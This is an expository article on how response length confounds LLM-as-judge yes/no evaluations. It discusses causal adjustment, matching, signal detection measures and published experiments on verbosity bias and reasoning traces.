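# Response length as a confound in chain-of-thought evaluations: testing whether verbosity drives yes/no judgements

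## How length can enter a yes/no judgement

A language model can act as a judge by answering a yes/no question about a text, such as whether an answer is correct or whether a proof contains an error. Developers use these verdicts to score other models because human graders are slow and expensive. The texts are often long, since many current models write out their working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. Texts that differ in the property a researcher wants to study usually differ in length too, and length alone may explain the verdicts.

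Suppose a team wants to know whether a new training method makes a model reason better. It collects 200 traces from the old model and 200 from the new one, on the same questions, and asks a judge whether the final answer in each trace is correct. The judge says yes to 100 of the old traces and 134 of the new ones, so the yes rate, the share of traces judged correct, rises from 50% to 67%. But the new traces also average 900 tokens, against 400 for the old. (A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes, a short word or a piece of a longer one.) This difference in length is a length confound, because it accompanies the change in training method and could explain the higher yes rate instead.

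In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) show judges a question and an answer, either alone or with the trace that led to the answer. One question is when Toyota first came to the United States. The trace puts the first exports in the 1950s, names a car sold in 1958, mentions that some sources might give 1957 for the initial import, and ends with 1958 as the answer. The reference answer is 1957. Much of the trace's length comes from revisiting the date.

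### Text a judge reads, text a model writes

In the Toyota case, the relevant length is that of the trace the judge reads. The trace is complete before the judge starts, so an experimenter can pad or cut it without changing the judge. Any change in the verdict must then come from how the judge reads the altered trace.

Length can also be a property of the reasoning a model writes before its own verdict, rather than of the evidence it is given. A model that has to decide whether 1958 is right may answer at once, or it may write 2,000 tokens first. Each token takes another round of computation, and later tokens build on earlier ones. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) sets out two rival accounts of why written reasoning improves answers. One is that the text contains useful facts and intermediate values. The other is that more tokens allow more serial computation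 before the model commits to an answer, more or less regardless of their content.

A single experiment can involve both the length of the response being judged and the length of the judge's own reasoning. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) ask judges to look for errors in step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. They switched off the judges' own reasoning for the main study, because reasoning of variable length would have broken the equal budgets their comparison required, and switched it back on in a separate run. A report that "longer reasoning" changed a verdict is hard to use unless it specifies whose reasoning was longer, since a judge that is misled by other models' long reasoning might not change its verdict when it writes more itself.

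### By-product, carrier or cue

Knowing where the extra length occurs does not show whether it affects the verdict. The Toyota trace may be long because the question was hard for the model, and models answer hard questions wrongly more often. Difficulty would then both lengthen the trace and change the verdict a good judge should give, so length and verdict would be correlated without either affecting the other. Wang and Reid point out that, in written reasoning, a model's longer traces come disproportionately from its harder attempts, so a raw comparison of long and short traces can make length look harmful when it has no effect.

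In this case, the evaluation needs to hold difficulty fixed because it affects both length and verdict. In a causal diagram, where arrows run from causes to their effects, difficulty opens a "back-door path" between length and verdict. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2020) explains that controlling for the common cause blocks this path. Comparing long and short traces on the same question largely controls for difficulty.

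Holding length fixed can create a difference in difficulty that the full data did not contain. If both models write more on harder questions, and the new model writes more than the old one on every question, a team that compares only traces of about 600 tokens will tend to compare the new model's answers to easy questions with the old model's answers to hard ones.

Longer responses can also contain more useful content. The aside about 1957 lengthens the Toyota trace, and it is probably the most useful sentence there for anyone checking the answer. A second method or a worked check also adds length. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), which concerns judges of answers about images, notes that more informative answers are usually longer, so it measures the effects of informativeness and length on the judge separately. For length, it subtracts the judge's accuracy on pairs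 where the shorter answer is the preferred one from its accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is.

Now suppose that the new training method taught the model to check its work, and that the checks caused the extra yes judgements. The checks are then part of the effect the team wants to measure, and adjusting for length would remove some of that effect. Statisticians call this overcontrol. *Bad Controls*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, demonstrates it with 10,000 simulated cases in which x affects y only through z. A regression of y on x alone estimates the effect at 1.03, close to the true value of 1. When z is added, the estimate for x drops to 0.02. That is a correct estimate of the effect x has apart from z, but someone who reads it as the whole effect will conclude that x does nothing. *Statistical Control Requires Causal Justification* warns more generally that a badly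 chosen control can leave an estimate more biased than no control at all. The damage is harder to see with reasoning traces than in the simulation, because length tracks content only loosely. The adjustment therefore removes only a share of the effect, and the size of that share can't be determined from the adjustment itself.

The remaining possibility is that length itself acts as a cue. If someone restated every step of the Toyota trace twice, a careful checker would have nothing new to go on, but a judge might still take the longer version for more thorough work. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) calls this kind of preference length bias or verbosity bias. Here it does make sense to hold length fixed, or better, to hold the content fixed and vary the length. The survey cautions that a wordier rewrite with no new information may still change a text's fluency and style, so even this test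 can pick up something besides length.

Length alone may act as a cue when one model judges another's text. When a model writes out its reasoning before giving its own answer, there is no second model to influence. If contentless tokens help at all in this case, they help by giving the model more steps of computation before it answers.

When most people speak of "controlling for length", they assume that length itself acts as a cue to the judge. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) corrects a benchmark in which a judge compares two models' answers to the same instruction. It estimates what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long, and it classes length among the "undesirable mediators" between a model and its score. Calling length undesirable is fair if the extra words add no content, but unfair to a model whose answers are longer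 because they contain more.

### Yes rate, sensitivity and criterion

Even with the causes sorted out, the yes rate is a poor thing to measure on its own. The judge gave 34 more yeses to the new traces, and whether that is good news depends on where they fell. Suppose that in each set 100 traces end in a correct answer and 100 in a wrong one, and that the verdicts split like this:

| | Old traces (about 400 tokens) | New traces (about 900 tokens) |
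|---|---|---|
| Yes to traces with a correct answer | 69 of 100 | 84 of 100 |
| Yes to traces with a wrong answer | 31 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Yes rate | 50% | 67% |
| Verdicts that are right | 69% | 67% |
| Sensitivity, d' | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Criterion, c | 0.00 | −0.50 |

The last two rows come from signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to the perception of faint signals. The theory supposes that each item gives the judge some amount of evidence for yes, that this amount varies from item to item, and that the judge says yes whenever it exceeds a threshold. Two rates describe the outcome. H, the hit rate, is the yes rate on items that deserve yes, and F, the false-alarm rate, is the yes rate on items that deserve no. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

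d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion to a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is 0.99 and z(0.31) is −0.50. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the average evidence from items that deserve a yes and the average from items that don't. When d' is zero, the judge cannot tell the two kinds of item apart. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A judge with a negative c says yes readily, whether or not the item deserves it.

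In the invented case, the longer traces brought 15 more hits and 19 more false alarms. The judge separates right answers from wrong ones exactly as well as before, but it now says yes more often to both. The yes rate cannot show this because it also depends on the mix of items. With H and F at their old values, it would reach 67% if 190 of the 200 answers were correct. Plain accuracy is little better, since it fell by two points while sensitivity did not change. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) object to single accuracy figures on these grounds in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*. They study models deciding whether to act, where one figure cannot distinguish a model that fails to recognise when action is warranted from one that recognises it but does not act.

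Published figures sometimes need converting before anyone can compute d' or c from them. Tu and colleagues report a "pass rate", which is the yes rate, and give "overconfidence" and "conservativeness" as shares of all the answers judged. F is overconfidence divided by the share of answers that are wrong. Dividing conservativeness by the share that are right gives the miss rate, and H is one minus the miss rate.

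According to Stanislaw and Todorov, d' is independent of the judge's leniency only if the evidence is normally distributed with the same spread for both kinds of item, and yes/no data alone are not enough to test this assumption. A hit or false-alarm rate of exactly 0 or 1 also makes z infinite. One fix, the loglinear correction, adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms and 1 to the number of items of each kind. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies this correction to models' refusals of safe and unsafe requests.

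The sign of c depends on the question. Mazaheri and Mazaheri ask for errors, so a judge with a high c is reluctant to report one and so is lenient towards the work. They also point out that when H and F come from separate samples, the standard error of a change in d' is exactly twice that of a change in c, because c halves the sum of z(H) and z(F). This matters for null results, because an experiment can detect a shift in criterion and miss a shift in sensitivity of the same size.

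A criterion also reflects any preference for the word "yes" or "no" itself. Dong and colleagues separate this preference from the evidence threshold by also asking each question in reversed wordings, so that "no" means what "yes" meant in the original. A preference for one word pushes the two results in opposite directions, while a real threshold on the evidence appears in both.

### Separate verdicts and choices between two texts

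Much of the work on length and judges uses a different task, in which the judge sees two texts and picks the better one. General leniency does not affect this choice, because the judge compares the two texts' evidence directly, without a threshold. When the judge gives a separate verdict on each text, it compares the evidence with a threshold, so a lower threshold produces more yeses overall. Stanislaw and Todorov's conversion between the tasks equates a d' of 0.99 with picking the correct trace over a wrong one about 76% of the time. The invented judge would score 76% on pairs of old traces and on pairs of new ones, because its increased leniency would not affect the scores.

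A choice between two alternatives is free of the judge's criterion only if the judge has no prior leaning towards one of them. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* notes that choices can show a position bias, where single verdicts show a criterion bias. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* treats choices as criterion-free only if the observer would pick either position equally often when there is no signal. Showing each pair in both orders guards against position bias.

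A preference for length does not cancel in the same way. Two explanations fit the table equally well, with identical H, F, d' and c. The judge's threshold may have dropped for the new set, or the threshold may have stayed the same while each long trace, right or wrong, gave half a standard deviation more apparent evidence. A choice between a long text and a short one can distinguish them. If the threshold moved, the judge still picks the correct trace 76% of the time. If length adds apparent evidence, the judge picks a correct long trace over a wrong short one about 85% of the time, and a correct short trace over a wrong long one only about 64%. A preference for longer texts in pairwise tests is therefore evidence about the effect of length, but it does not show how often the same judge would say yes to either text alone.

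Comparing unaltered outputs cannot separate length's roles as by-product, carrier and cue, so experimenters also change length on purpose. They can lengthen the text that a judge reads by adding filler or by spelling out the same steps in more words. They can also truncate that text, though the judge may penalise it for being visibly incomplete, regardless of its length. They can cut a model's own reasoning by early answering, which means stopping it partway and asking for the verdict at once. They can also force verbosity by instructing the model to write more than it would by default or by preventing it from stopping.

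## Adjusting and matching for length in ordinary outputs

The easiest way to study length is to leave the outputs unchanged. A researcher collects responses from an ordinary evaluation, records the length and verdict of each, and checks whether the two are correlated. In models that reason before they answer, there is usually a correlation, and longer responses tend to be worse.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, sorted responses to six mathematics benchmarks by length and counted the right and wrong answers at each length. Longer responses were more often wrong, especially beyond 10,000 tokens. Part of this comes from the limit of about 32,000 tokens per response, since responses that came close to it were almost always wrong because they ran out of tokens. But the trend also appeared among complete responses well under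 the limit. It was stronger in models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, than in models trained on worked solutions.

In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) collected ten answers to every question from two small reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B and DeepScaleR-1.5B. On MATH, a set of competition problems, DeepScaleR's right answers averaged 2,460 tokens and its wrong ones 6,106, and the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.68. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, R1-Distill's right answers averaged 667 tokens and its wrong ones 842, with a correlation of only −0.16. Su and colleagues capped every answer at 8,000 tokens, so some of the long wrong answers on MATH were probably cut off.

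The direction can also reverse. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) reports that the rank correlation between the number of reasoning steps and success on programming tasks was 0.79 for one model and 0.22 for o3-mini.

### How difficulty produces a correlation

Suppose a judge marks 400 responses, 200 to easy questions and 200 to hard ones. Whatever their length, it says yes to 90% of the responses to easy questions and 40% of those to hard ones. The model writes long responses to 20% of the easy questions and 80% of the hard ones.

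| | Yes to long responses | Yes to short responses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 36 of 40 (90%) | 144 of 160 (90%) |
| Hard questions | 64 of 160 (40%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| All questions | 100 of 200 (50%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |

Across all questions, long responses get a yes 50% of the time and short ones 80%, a correlation of −0.31 between length and yes. Yet length affects none of the verdicts. The gap arises because most of the long responses answer hard questions, and responses to hard questions get fewer yeses. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in pooled data vanishes or reverses within the groups.

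Comparing long and short responses within each row removes the gap, but only because the table labels every question's difficulty correctly. If the labels were wrong for a quarter of the easy questions and a quarter of the hard ones, long responses to questions labelled "easy" would get a yes 61% of the time and short ones 86%. For questions labelled "hard", the figures would be 44% and 69%. The gap within each group would still be 25 points, so the adjustment would remove only 5 of the 30 spurious points. Difficulty levels that come with a benchmark usually reflect what people find hard, and they may predict what a particular model finds hard no better than the labels in this example.

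Real models do write more on harder questions, up to a point. On MATH, Su and colleagues found that DeepScaleR averaged 1,691 tokens on questions that both it and R1-Distill always answered correctly, and 2,833 on those that only DeepScaleR always answered correctly. The second group is probably harder, since R1-Distill sometimes failed on it. DeepScaleR made no mistakes in either group, so mistakes cannot explain the extra length. But the relationship doesn't hold for the hardest questions, which makes length a poor measure of difficulty. DeepScaleR averaged 5,846 tokens on questions that neither model ever solved, fewer than the 6,646 it averaged on those that only R1-Distill always got wrong.

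### Several answers to the same question

Comparing one model's answers to the same question avoids the need for difficulty labels. Su and colleagues ranked each set of ten answers from shortest to longest. On MATH, R1-Distill was most accurate in its second-shortest answers and DeepScaleR in its shortest. On GSM8K, R1-Distill was most accurate in its fourth-shortest answers and DeepScaleR in its second-shortest. In every case, accuracy declined towards the longest answers. The shortest answer was correct for more than 60% of questions.

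*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compares each answer's length with that of the model's correct answers to the same question. Length mattered mainly on questions that the model solved some of the time. On those, accuracy peaked at or just below the average length of a correct answer and fell on either side. Accuracy stayed high at nearly every length on easy questions and low on the hardest ones. This is partly arithmetic, because accuracy cannot vary with length on a question that a model always or never solves. Same-question comparisons therefore get nearly all their evidence from questions of medium difficulty.

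*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) controls for differences between questions and still finds that shorter traces are associated with higher accuracy in most models, on both mathematics problems and graduate-level science questions. It also finds that the share of failed steps in a trace predicts accuracy more consistently than length does. A model that follows a dead end writes more and is also more likely to finish with a wrong answer. Two attempts at the same question can therefore differ in difficulty, since a model may find a short method the first time and get lost in a long calculation the second.

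### Pairs that follow the same plan

Wang and Reid dealt with this by holding the approach fixed as well as the question. They randomly sampled many answers to each question from the same model, then selected pairs in which both answers committed to the same reasoning plan and the longer had at least 1.5 times as many tokens as the shorter. They didn't rewrite any answers, so each is one the model produced naturally. They measured the accuracy of the longer answers minus that of the shorter ones.

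This design relies on a judge to decide which answers share a plan. The first judge, Qwen3-Next-80B, read each pair of traces with the numbers masked and classed them as equivalent, not equivalent or ambiguous. On GSM8K, a program first discarded pairs whose arithmetic operations did not depend on each other in the same way. That filter does not work on the symbolic problems of MATH-500, a selection of 500 questions from MATH, so the judge decided alone there. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then repeated the task on 6,065 MATH-500 pairs. These were all the pairs with one right and one wrong answer, since only those can move the difference away from zero, and a sample of the rest.

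Wang and Reid tested 25 models on MATH-500 and about 13 on GSM8K. In Qwen3-4B's unmatched traces, length and accuracy had a correlation of −0.252, and this fell to about zero once the pairs shared a plan. The pooled differences in accuracy on MATH-500, with confidence intervals, were as follows:

| Models | Qwen3-Next matches the plans | Claude Opus 4.8 matches the plans |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | +0.019 (0.010 to 0.027) | +0.032 (0.022 to 0.043) |
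| Independently trained reasoning models | −0.005 (−0.010 to 0.000) | −0.007 (−0.012 to −0.001) |
| Non-reasoning models | +0.004 (−0.016 to 0.023) | −0.024 (−0.046 to −0.002) |

For the independently trained reasoning models, which include Magistral, gpt-oss and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, longer answers were about half a percentage point less accurate, which is practically no difference. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models gained about two points from longer answers. Other models with the same base, teacher and training recipe gained nothing, so Wang and Reid attribute the gain to a peculiarity of those released models. On GSM8K, longer answers also helped some non-reasoning models, by as much as 0.079 for Mistral-7B.

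Wang and Reid also examined what the longer traces added. A labeller that did not know which answers were right tagged the extra material in each longer trace. Elaborating or restating a step was no more common in pairs where the longer answer won than in pairs where it lost. In the DeepSeek models, checking a step and substituting a result back into the problem were both more common in the wins. Checking was also more common in the wins of the independently trained models. A second labeller agreed, and two word-frequency analyses, which used no language model, pointed in the same direction.

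The labels also show how much the matching leaves uncontrolled. Two traces can follow the same plan while only one checks its work, so they differ in content as well as length. The near-zero result therefore reflects both the extra length and its content. Checking is the most likely reason longer answers won where they did, but this isn't proven, because Wang and Reid did not assign checks at random and a model may check more on attempts that are already going well.

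The pairing also discards every question on which a model's long and short answers followed different plans. Long reasoning might help mostly by letting a model detect a bad plan and switch to a better one, and the design leaves out those cases.

The choice of judge also affects the estimate for the non-reasoning models. Changing the judge moved it from slightly positive to negative, with an interval that excludes zero. Wang and Reid describe their result as independent of the judge, but that holds only for the reasoning models. The Qwen judge may also favor longer texts, since it accepted wordy texts more readily than terse ones when Wang and Reid used it on rewritten traces.

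These results concern accuracy, mostly on mathematics problems, and do not carry over directly to yes/no verdicts. If longer reasoning only shifted a model's criterion for answering yes, hits and false alarms could rise together and leave accuracy unchanged, so a same-plan comparison would show no effect.

### Regression on the length of the text a judge reads

Length in the text that a judge reads raises the same problem, and Dubois and colleagues addressed it in 2024 with a regression. Their benchmark, AlpacaEval, compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, which is also the judge. The regression predicts the judge's preference from three terms:

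P(judge prefers the model) = logistic(θ + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + ψ · γ)

The first term, θ, is the overall difference in quality between the model and the baseline. In the second term, ΔL is the length of the model's answer minus that of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is how strongly the judge responds to length. The tanh function flattens for large values, so the first hundred extra words count for more than the tenth hundred. In the third term, γ is the difficulty of the instruction and ψ is how differently the model and the baseline respond to difficulty. The logistic function turns the sum into a probability.

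After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculate the model's probability of winning on each instruction. The average of these probabilities is the length-controlled win rate. If the quality and difficulty terms add up to −0.5 for some instruction and the length term is 0.8, the sum is 0.3 and the model has a 57% chance of winning. Setting the length term to zero lowers that chance to 38%.

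The raw win rate was easy to manipulate. Against its own ordinary answers, GPT-4 Turbo scored 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. Length control narrowed that range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. For other models, much of the spread remained. Claude 2.1's raw score rose from 9.2% with the concise instruction to 24.4% with the detailed one, and its adjusted score rose from 18.2% to 30.3%. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved a Llama 3 model's length-controlled score between 23% and 29% by changing only the requested length. Some of this movement may be legitimate, because a model told to be concise also leaves things out.

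Dubois and colleagues also checked their ranking against Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. Length control raised the correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. This agreement is only a partial test, because a judge that relies on a cue does well as long as the cue usually favors the better answer. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* demonstrates this with informativeness. Judges were right more than 65% of the time when the more informative answer was misleading in 32% of pairs. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, the judges did only slightly better than chance.

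For single yes/no verdicts, the equivalent regression predicts a yes from the training method, the length of the trace and the question. The coefficient on the training method is then the difference adjusted for length. This works only if the two sets of traces overlap in length. In the example where the old traces averaged 400 tokens and a 50% yes rate, and the new ones 900 tokens and 67%, suppose that no old trace is longer than 600 tokens and that the yes rate among them rises from 45% at 300 tokens to 55% at 500. If the rise continues in a straight line, old traces of 900 tokens would get a yes 75% of the time, and the new method is eight points worse. If the rise stops at 500 tokens, the figure would be 55%, and the new method is 12 points better. No old trace is long enough to show which is right. The new traces can be used to estimate the effect of length in their own range, but that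 helps only if length affects verdicts on both models' traces in the same way. Otherwise the result depends on the curve the analyst chose, such as tanh.

Adjustment also goes wrong when answers are short because they failed. Dubois and colleagues showed this by attacking their own method. They cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, keeping only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but because the very short answers lost, the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. A penalty on large values of φ reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure. The attack gained much more, 40.8 points, against a simpler method that averages the win rates for answers longer and shorter than the baseline's. Such averages become unstable when either group contains few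 answers.

The regression also cannot separate length from the content that comes with it. According to *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), the length coefficient measures whatever part of an answer's apparent quality correlates with length, so it is not a fixed property of the judge. The paper also tested 15 judges on material in which wordiness was unrelated to quality by design. Even there, correcting a judge that had little bias toward wordiness made the ranking worse. With Claude Haiku as the judge, the share of the truly best items that the ranking recovered fell from 0.93 to 0.87.

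Overcorrection of this kind may be a bigger risk with newer judges. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured the verbosity bias of 21 judges on MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversational questions. The bias was below 0.011 for every judge, about a tenth of the effects that studies reported in 2023. The paper warns against generalising from this result, which relied on one scoring rubric and one definition of a length difference. The judges also chose between two answers, so the result doesn't show how length affects a judge's verdict on a single text.

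### Reference answers of similar length

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) matches the compared answers for length instead of correcting the result afterwards. AlpacaEval compares every answer to an instruction with the same reference answer, regardless of length. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write five references for each instruction, one in each 200-word band up to 1,000 words. Their version, AdapAlpaca, compares a 350-word answer with the reference that is 200 to 400 words long.

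They based this on an account of what a win rate measures, in which the quality a judge perceives in an answer is the sum of its desirability and its information mass. Desirability is the probability that the judge accepts the answer. It depends on things like consistency and toxicity, and is independent of length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they estimate by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the instruction. To test the split, they pasted the same answer three times. This added length but no information, and the win rate fell below the original's 50%. Asking GPT-4 for more detail raised both the information mass and the win rate, and asking for concise answers lowered both.

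If length affects judgements mainly because longer responses contain more information, matching on length is overcontrol. Hu and colleagues accept this because they want a measure of quality that a model cannot raise just by writing more.

They also collected human votes on three kinds of GPT-4 answer. The third kind came from a prompt that asked for detail, relevance and logic together. The figures are win rates in per cent:

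| GPT-4's answers | People, AlpacaEval | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | People, AdapAlpaca | Judge, AdapAlpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

Hu and colleagues criticise the length-controlled rate because it differs from the human votes by up to 24 points. That comparison isn't quite fair, because the people voting on AlpacaEval saw answers of unequal length, whereas the rate estimates what the judge would prefer if the lengths were equal. Comparing people and the judge on the same pairs makes more sense. The raw judge was three to five points away from the people on AlpacaEval and about one point away on AdapAlpaca, so matching brought the two closer by only a few points. The human votes changed more. Concise answers won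 10.8% of the time against the standard reference and 29.6% against references of similar length, so people favoured the longer answers too.

Hu and colleagues then used the method to test whether direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, improves a model or just lengthens its answers. In the largest version of TÜLU 2, DPO increased the average answer from 184 to 267 words. It raised the win rate by 8.3 points on AlpacaEval and by 7.0 points on the length-matched AdapAlpaca. In the smallest version, the gains were 4.7 and 3.2 points. After matching for length, about five sixths of the gain remains in the largest version and about two thirds in the smallest.

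But AdapAlpaca matches each answer's length to a reference, not to the answer from the other version of the model. When DPO lengthens an answer from 190 words to 260, the new answer is compared with a different, longer reference, and part of the change in win rate may come from that switch. The length bands are also wide enough to count 210 and 390 words as equal. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that fitting a text to a set length can change its meaning or quality, and that GPT-4 both wrote the references and judged the answers.

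### Traces of equal length before and after training

Matching by length can also be applied to a judge's yes/no verdicts on single traces. In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with a length penalty, which reduced the reward for a correct answer if it was long compared with the model's other correct answers to the same problem. They then gave the model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards one option, and kept the cases in which the hint made it switch to that option. A trace counted as faithful if a judge decided that it presented the answer as depending on the hint.

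The penalty made the model's traces shorter and raised the share that the judge called faithful. That share may have risen only because short traces were already more faithful and the trained model wrote more of them. To test this, the researchers grouped the traces by length and compared the models within each group. Among traces of similar length, the judge still called a larger share faithful for models with a stronger penalty.

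The researchers estimated how much of the increase the change in length could explain by applying the original model's yes rate at each length to the trained model's mix of lengths. For example, suppose the original model is faithful in 60% of its short traces and 40% of its long ones, and writes equal numbers of each, so its overall rate is 50%. If the trained model writes 80% short traces, the calculation predicts 56%. If the observed rate is 65%, the mix of lengths explains 6 of the 15 extra points and leaves 9 unexplained. In the experiment, about 59% of the increase remained unexplained for the model with the strongest penalty.

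That remainder comes from comparing traces of the same length, so a judge that merely preferred short traces could not produce it. A change in length could account for the other 41%, but length didn't necessarily cause it. The original model's short traces may have been more faithful because they answered different questions or responded to different hints.

Traces of equal length can also differ in how the model reasoned. The researchers counted how often each model wrote "wait", as a sign that it was reconsidering. Training with the length penalty made "wait" rarer overall but more common in short traces. A trace that is short for the original model may be ordinary for the trained one, so a length group can contain unusual traces from one model and typical traces from the other.

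Matching can also create a difference in difficulty, as it did in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which examines whether an error in a model's reasoning carries through to its answer. Overall, 33.5% of early errors, 27.4% of middle errors and 22.5% of late errors carried through. A late error leaves fewer steps in which to correct it or build on it, so the study also compared only cases with three or four steps remaining. The rates became 29.4%, 23.1% and 30.6%, which made late errors the most likely to carry through. However, matching on remaining steps had changed the mix of tasks. The late errors in this group came from short chains of reasoning, many of them on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. On BBH, 38.1% of the late errors carried through, against 4.8% on GSM8K. The study did not have enough cases to hold remaining steps, error position and task difficulty fixed together,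 as a full analysis would require.

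## Adding length to the text a judge reads

Ordinary outputs don't show how a judge would judge the same answer at a different length. An experimenter can test this by adding text to the answer and running the judge again. The reasoning trace is the most natural text to add, because anyone who sets up a judge has to decide whether to include it. Tu and colleagues measured how including the trace changes the verdict.

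### The same answer with and without its trace

A generator model wrote a trace and then an answer for each question. Judges gave a verdict on that answer with and without seeing the trace, so the correct verdict was the same in both conditions.

The generators were DeepSeek-V3.1 and three Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The ten judges ranged from small open models such as Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Four datasets supplied 500 questions each. Natural Questions contains questions about single facts, such as when Toyota arrived in the United States, while HotpotQA questions require combining several facts. GSM8K and MATH-500 contain mathematics problems. Another model, Qwen2.5-72B, checked whether each answer matched the reference.

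The judges wrote no reasoning of their own, so only the text they read varied in length. They had to reply "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" if they were not. A "no" in this experiment therefore covers doubt as well as disagreement. A judge that reads the aside about 1957 in the Toyota trace might reasonably switch from "certain" to "uncertain" without deciding that 1958 is wrong.

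On Natural Questions, 23.2% of the answers Qwen3-8B generated were correct. As a judge, Qwen3-8B gave a yes verdict to 57.8% of all the answers when shown the answer alone and to 88.0% when also shown the reasoning trace. Adding the trace lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's yes rate from 43.0% to 18.8%. Agreement with the reference verdicts fell from 58.2% to 33.2% for Qwen3-8B and rose from 75.8% to 84.0% for Claude. Tu and colleagues conclude that reasoning misleads weak judges and that strong judges can partly use it as evidence.

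### What happened to sensitivity and criterion

Converting these results into sensitivity and criterion gives a different picture of the strong judges. Of all the answers, Qwen3-8B wrongly accepted 38.2% without the trace (the paper's "overconfidence") and wrongly rejected 3.6% (its "conservativeness"). Since 76.8% of the answers were wrong and 23.2% were right:

F = 38.2 / 76.8 = 0.497

H = 1 − 3.6 / 23.2 = 0.845

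d' = 1.015 − (−0.007) = 1.02

c = −(1.015 − 0.007) / 2 = −0.50

With the trace, the two shares are 65.8% and 1.0%, so F is 0.857 and H is 0.957. That gives a d' of 0.65 and a c of −1.39. For Claude, the shares go from 22.0% and 2.2% to 5.8% and 10.2%. F falls from 0.286 to 0.076 and H from 0.905 to 0.560. The same calculation for three more judges completes the table, in which each cell gives the value without the trace and then with it:

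| Judge | Yes rate (%) | Agreement (%) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8 → 88.0 | 58.2 → 33.2 | 1.02 → 0.65 | −0.50 → −1.39 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 32.2 → 63.6 | 79.4 → 52.8 | 1.54 → 0.87 | +0.10 → −0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 44.0 → 41.2 | 74.0 → 74.0 | 1.73 → 1.51 | −0.35 → −0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.8 → 35.4 | 63.4 → 76.2 | 1.49 → 1.40 | −0.62 → +0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0 → 18.8 | 75.8 → 84.0 | 1.88 → 1.59 | −0.37 → +0.64 |

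Claude agreed with the reference more often after reading the traces, but it did not separate right answers from wrong ones any better. Agreement rose because Claude rejected more answers, and about three quarters of the answers were wrong. A judge that rejected every answer would have agreed with the reference 76.8% of the time, slightly more often than Claude did without the traces. If half the answers had been right, the same hit and false-alarm rates would have given Claude 81% agreement without the traces and 74% with them.

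DeepSeek-V3.1, which the paper uses to illustrate effective use of reasoning, shows the same pattern. Its agreement rose by 13 points while its sensitivity stayed about the same.

The stricter verdicts can still be useful. In signal detection theory, the threshold that produces the most correct verdicts depends on how common correct answers are. For a judge with a d' of 1.59 and answers that are right 23.2% of the time, the best c is about +0.75. Claude's c of +0.64 with the trace is close to that, while its −0.37 was far too lenient. But if a user applied the with-trace setup to a better generator, whose answers were mostly right, Claude would reject many of them.

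The evidence for the shifts in criterion is much stronger than for the falls in sensitivity. Treating the two conditions as separate samples, theYES/NO change in d' has a standard error of about 0.27 for Qwen3-8B and 0.23 for Claude, and the change in c has half that. Their criterion shifts are more than six standard errors, and their falls in d' are less than one and a half. Only GLM-4-Z1-32B's fall in d', at about three standard errors, stands out on its own. Sensitivity fell for all ten judges on these questions, but they all read the same traces, so this is weaker evidence than ten independent results would be. Moving the threshold this far can also change d' by itself if the spread of the evidence differs between right and wrong answers.

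The HotpotQA results support the same reading for the weak judge, Qwen3-8B. Its criterion dropped from −0.27 to −1.02, while its d' barely changed, going from 0.73 to 0.83.

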